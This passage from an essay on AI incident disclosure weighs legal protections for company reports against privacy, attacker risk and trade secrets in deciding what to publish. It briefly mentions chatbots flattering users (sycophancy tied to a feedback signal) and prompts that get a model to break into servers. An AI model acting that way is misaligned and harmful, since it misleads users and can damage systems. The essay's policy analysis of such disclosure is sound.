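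Existing laws offer some protection to companies that report incidents. The European Commission states in its incident template for general-purpose models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. New York's law does not let private individuals sue over violations. California and New York exempt incident reports from public records requests. A court may still be able to order a company to hand over the underlying facts in another case.

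American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of an aviation accident out of lawsuits for damages, but leaves the factual evidence available to both sides. NASA accepts confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, and pilots who report promptly can avoid penalties for some unintentional violations. Both arrangements rest on the idea that people explain mistakes more honestly when their explanations will not be used to punish them.

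A similar rule for AI could protect a company's analysis of causes but not its dates, failure rates or logs, so an injured user could still prove what the model said and when the company knew. But the NTSB is independent, whereas AI companies would be writing about themselves, and a company could try to protect an embarrassing fact by putting it in the analysis. The protection would therefore suit an independent board's report much better than a company's own postmortem.

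It is also unclear how much less candid companies would be without such protection. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had special immunity, yet OpenAI called its release decision "the wrong call", and Anthropic regretted the claims it had made in July 2026. But OpenAI employees told The New York Times about stronger warnings than the company had described publicly. Either legal caution or embarrassment could explain the difference.

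Laws can also discourage companies from claiming too much. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The same exception would make sense for accounts of behavioral faults. It would protect a company that published a careful diagnosis and later found it was wrong, but not one that hid evidence against its diagnosis.

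### Privacy, attackers and trade secrets

User privacy is a strong reason not to publish real conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing names may not conceal who they are. But readers rarely need the original words. Engineers can invent a conversation that produces the same fault and publish it, along with how often the fault occurs. If the fault appears only in the real conversation, the company can say so and let an outside investigator examine that conversation under a confidentiality agreement. The company should also publish how it selected the conversations, because users who submit feedback may have different problems from everyone else.

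The risk of helping attackers depends on the fault. Instructions for making a chatbot flatter someone's business plan are harmless, but a prompt that gets a model to break into a server could be dangerous, particularly if it works on other companies' models. Security researchers commonly report such flaws privately and publish the details after a fix. AI developers could do the same, and the shared center that Longpre and colleagues propose would help, because one company's fix doesn't protect other companies' models. But attackers may already know about a flaw, so a company should not wait until every detail is safe to publish before warning users.

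Trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving fields empty. OpenAI might not want competitors to know the weights of its reward signals, but it could have published how much sycophancy fell when engineers removed the thumbs signal. Competitors would have learned little from that figure, because OpenAI had already disclosed that the signal existed. Prevalence, dates and corrections seldom reveal how to build a better model. They may reveal that a product was worse than customers thought, which is commercially sensitive but not a trade secret.

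When a company has to withhold something, it can say that it has done so. SB 53 requires this for the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the complete version for five years. The law has no such rule for public incident accounts, because it doesn't require developers to publish any.

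Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. New York will begin a year later. Anonymizing and combining the information protects companies, but it removes the details that connect a fault with a particular model, update or repair. The reports will also leave out incidents below the reporting threshold. An engineer at another company who wanted to know why a chatbot had begun to flatter its users would still depend on what the developer chose to publish.
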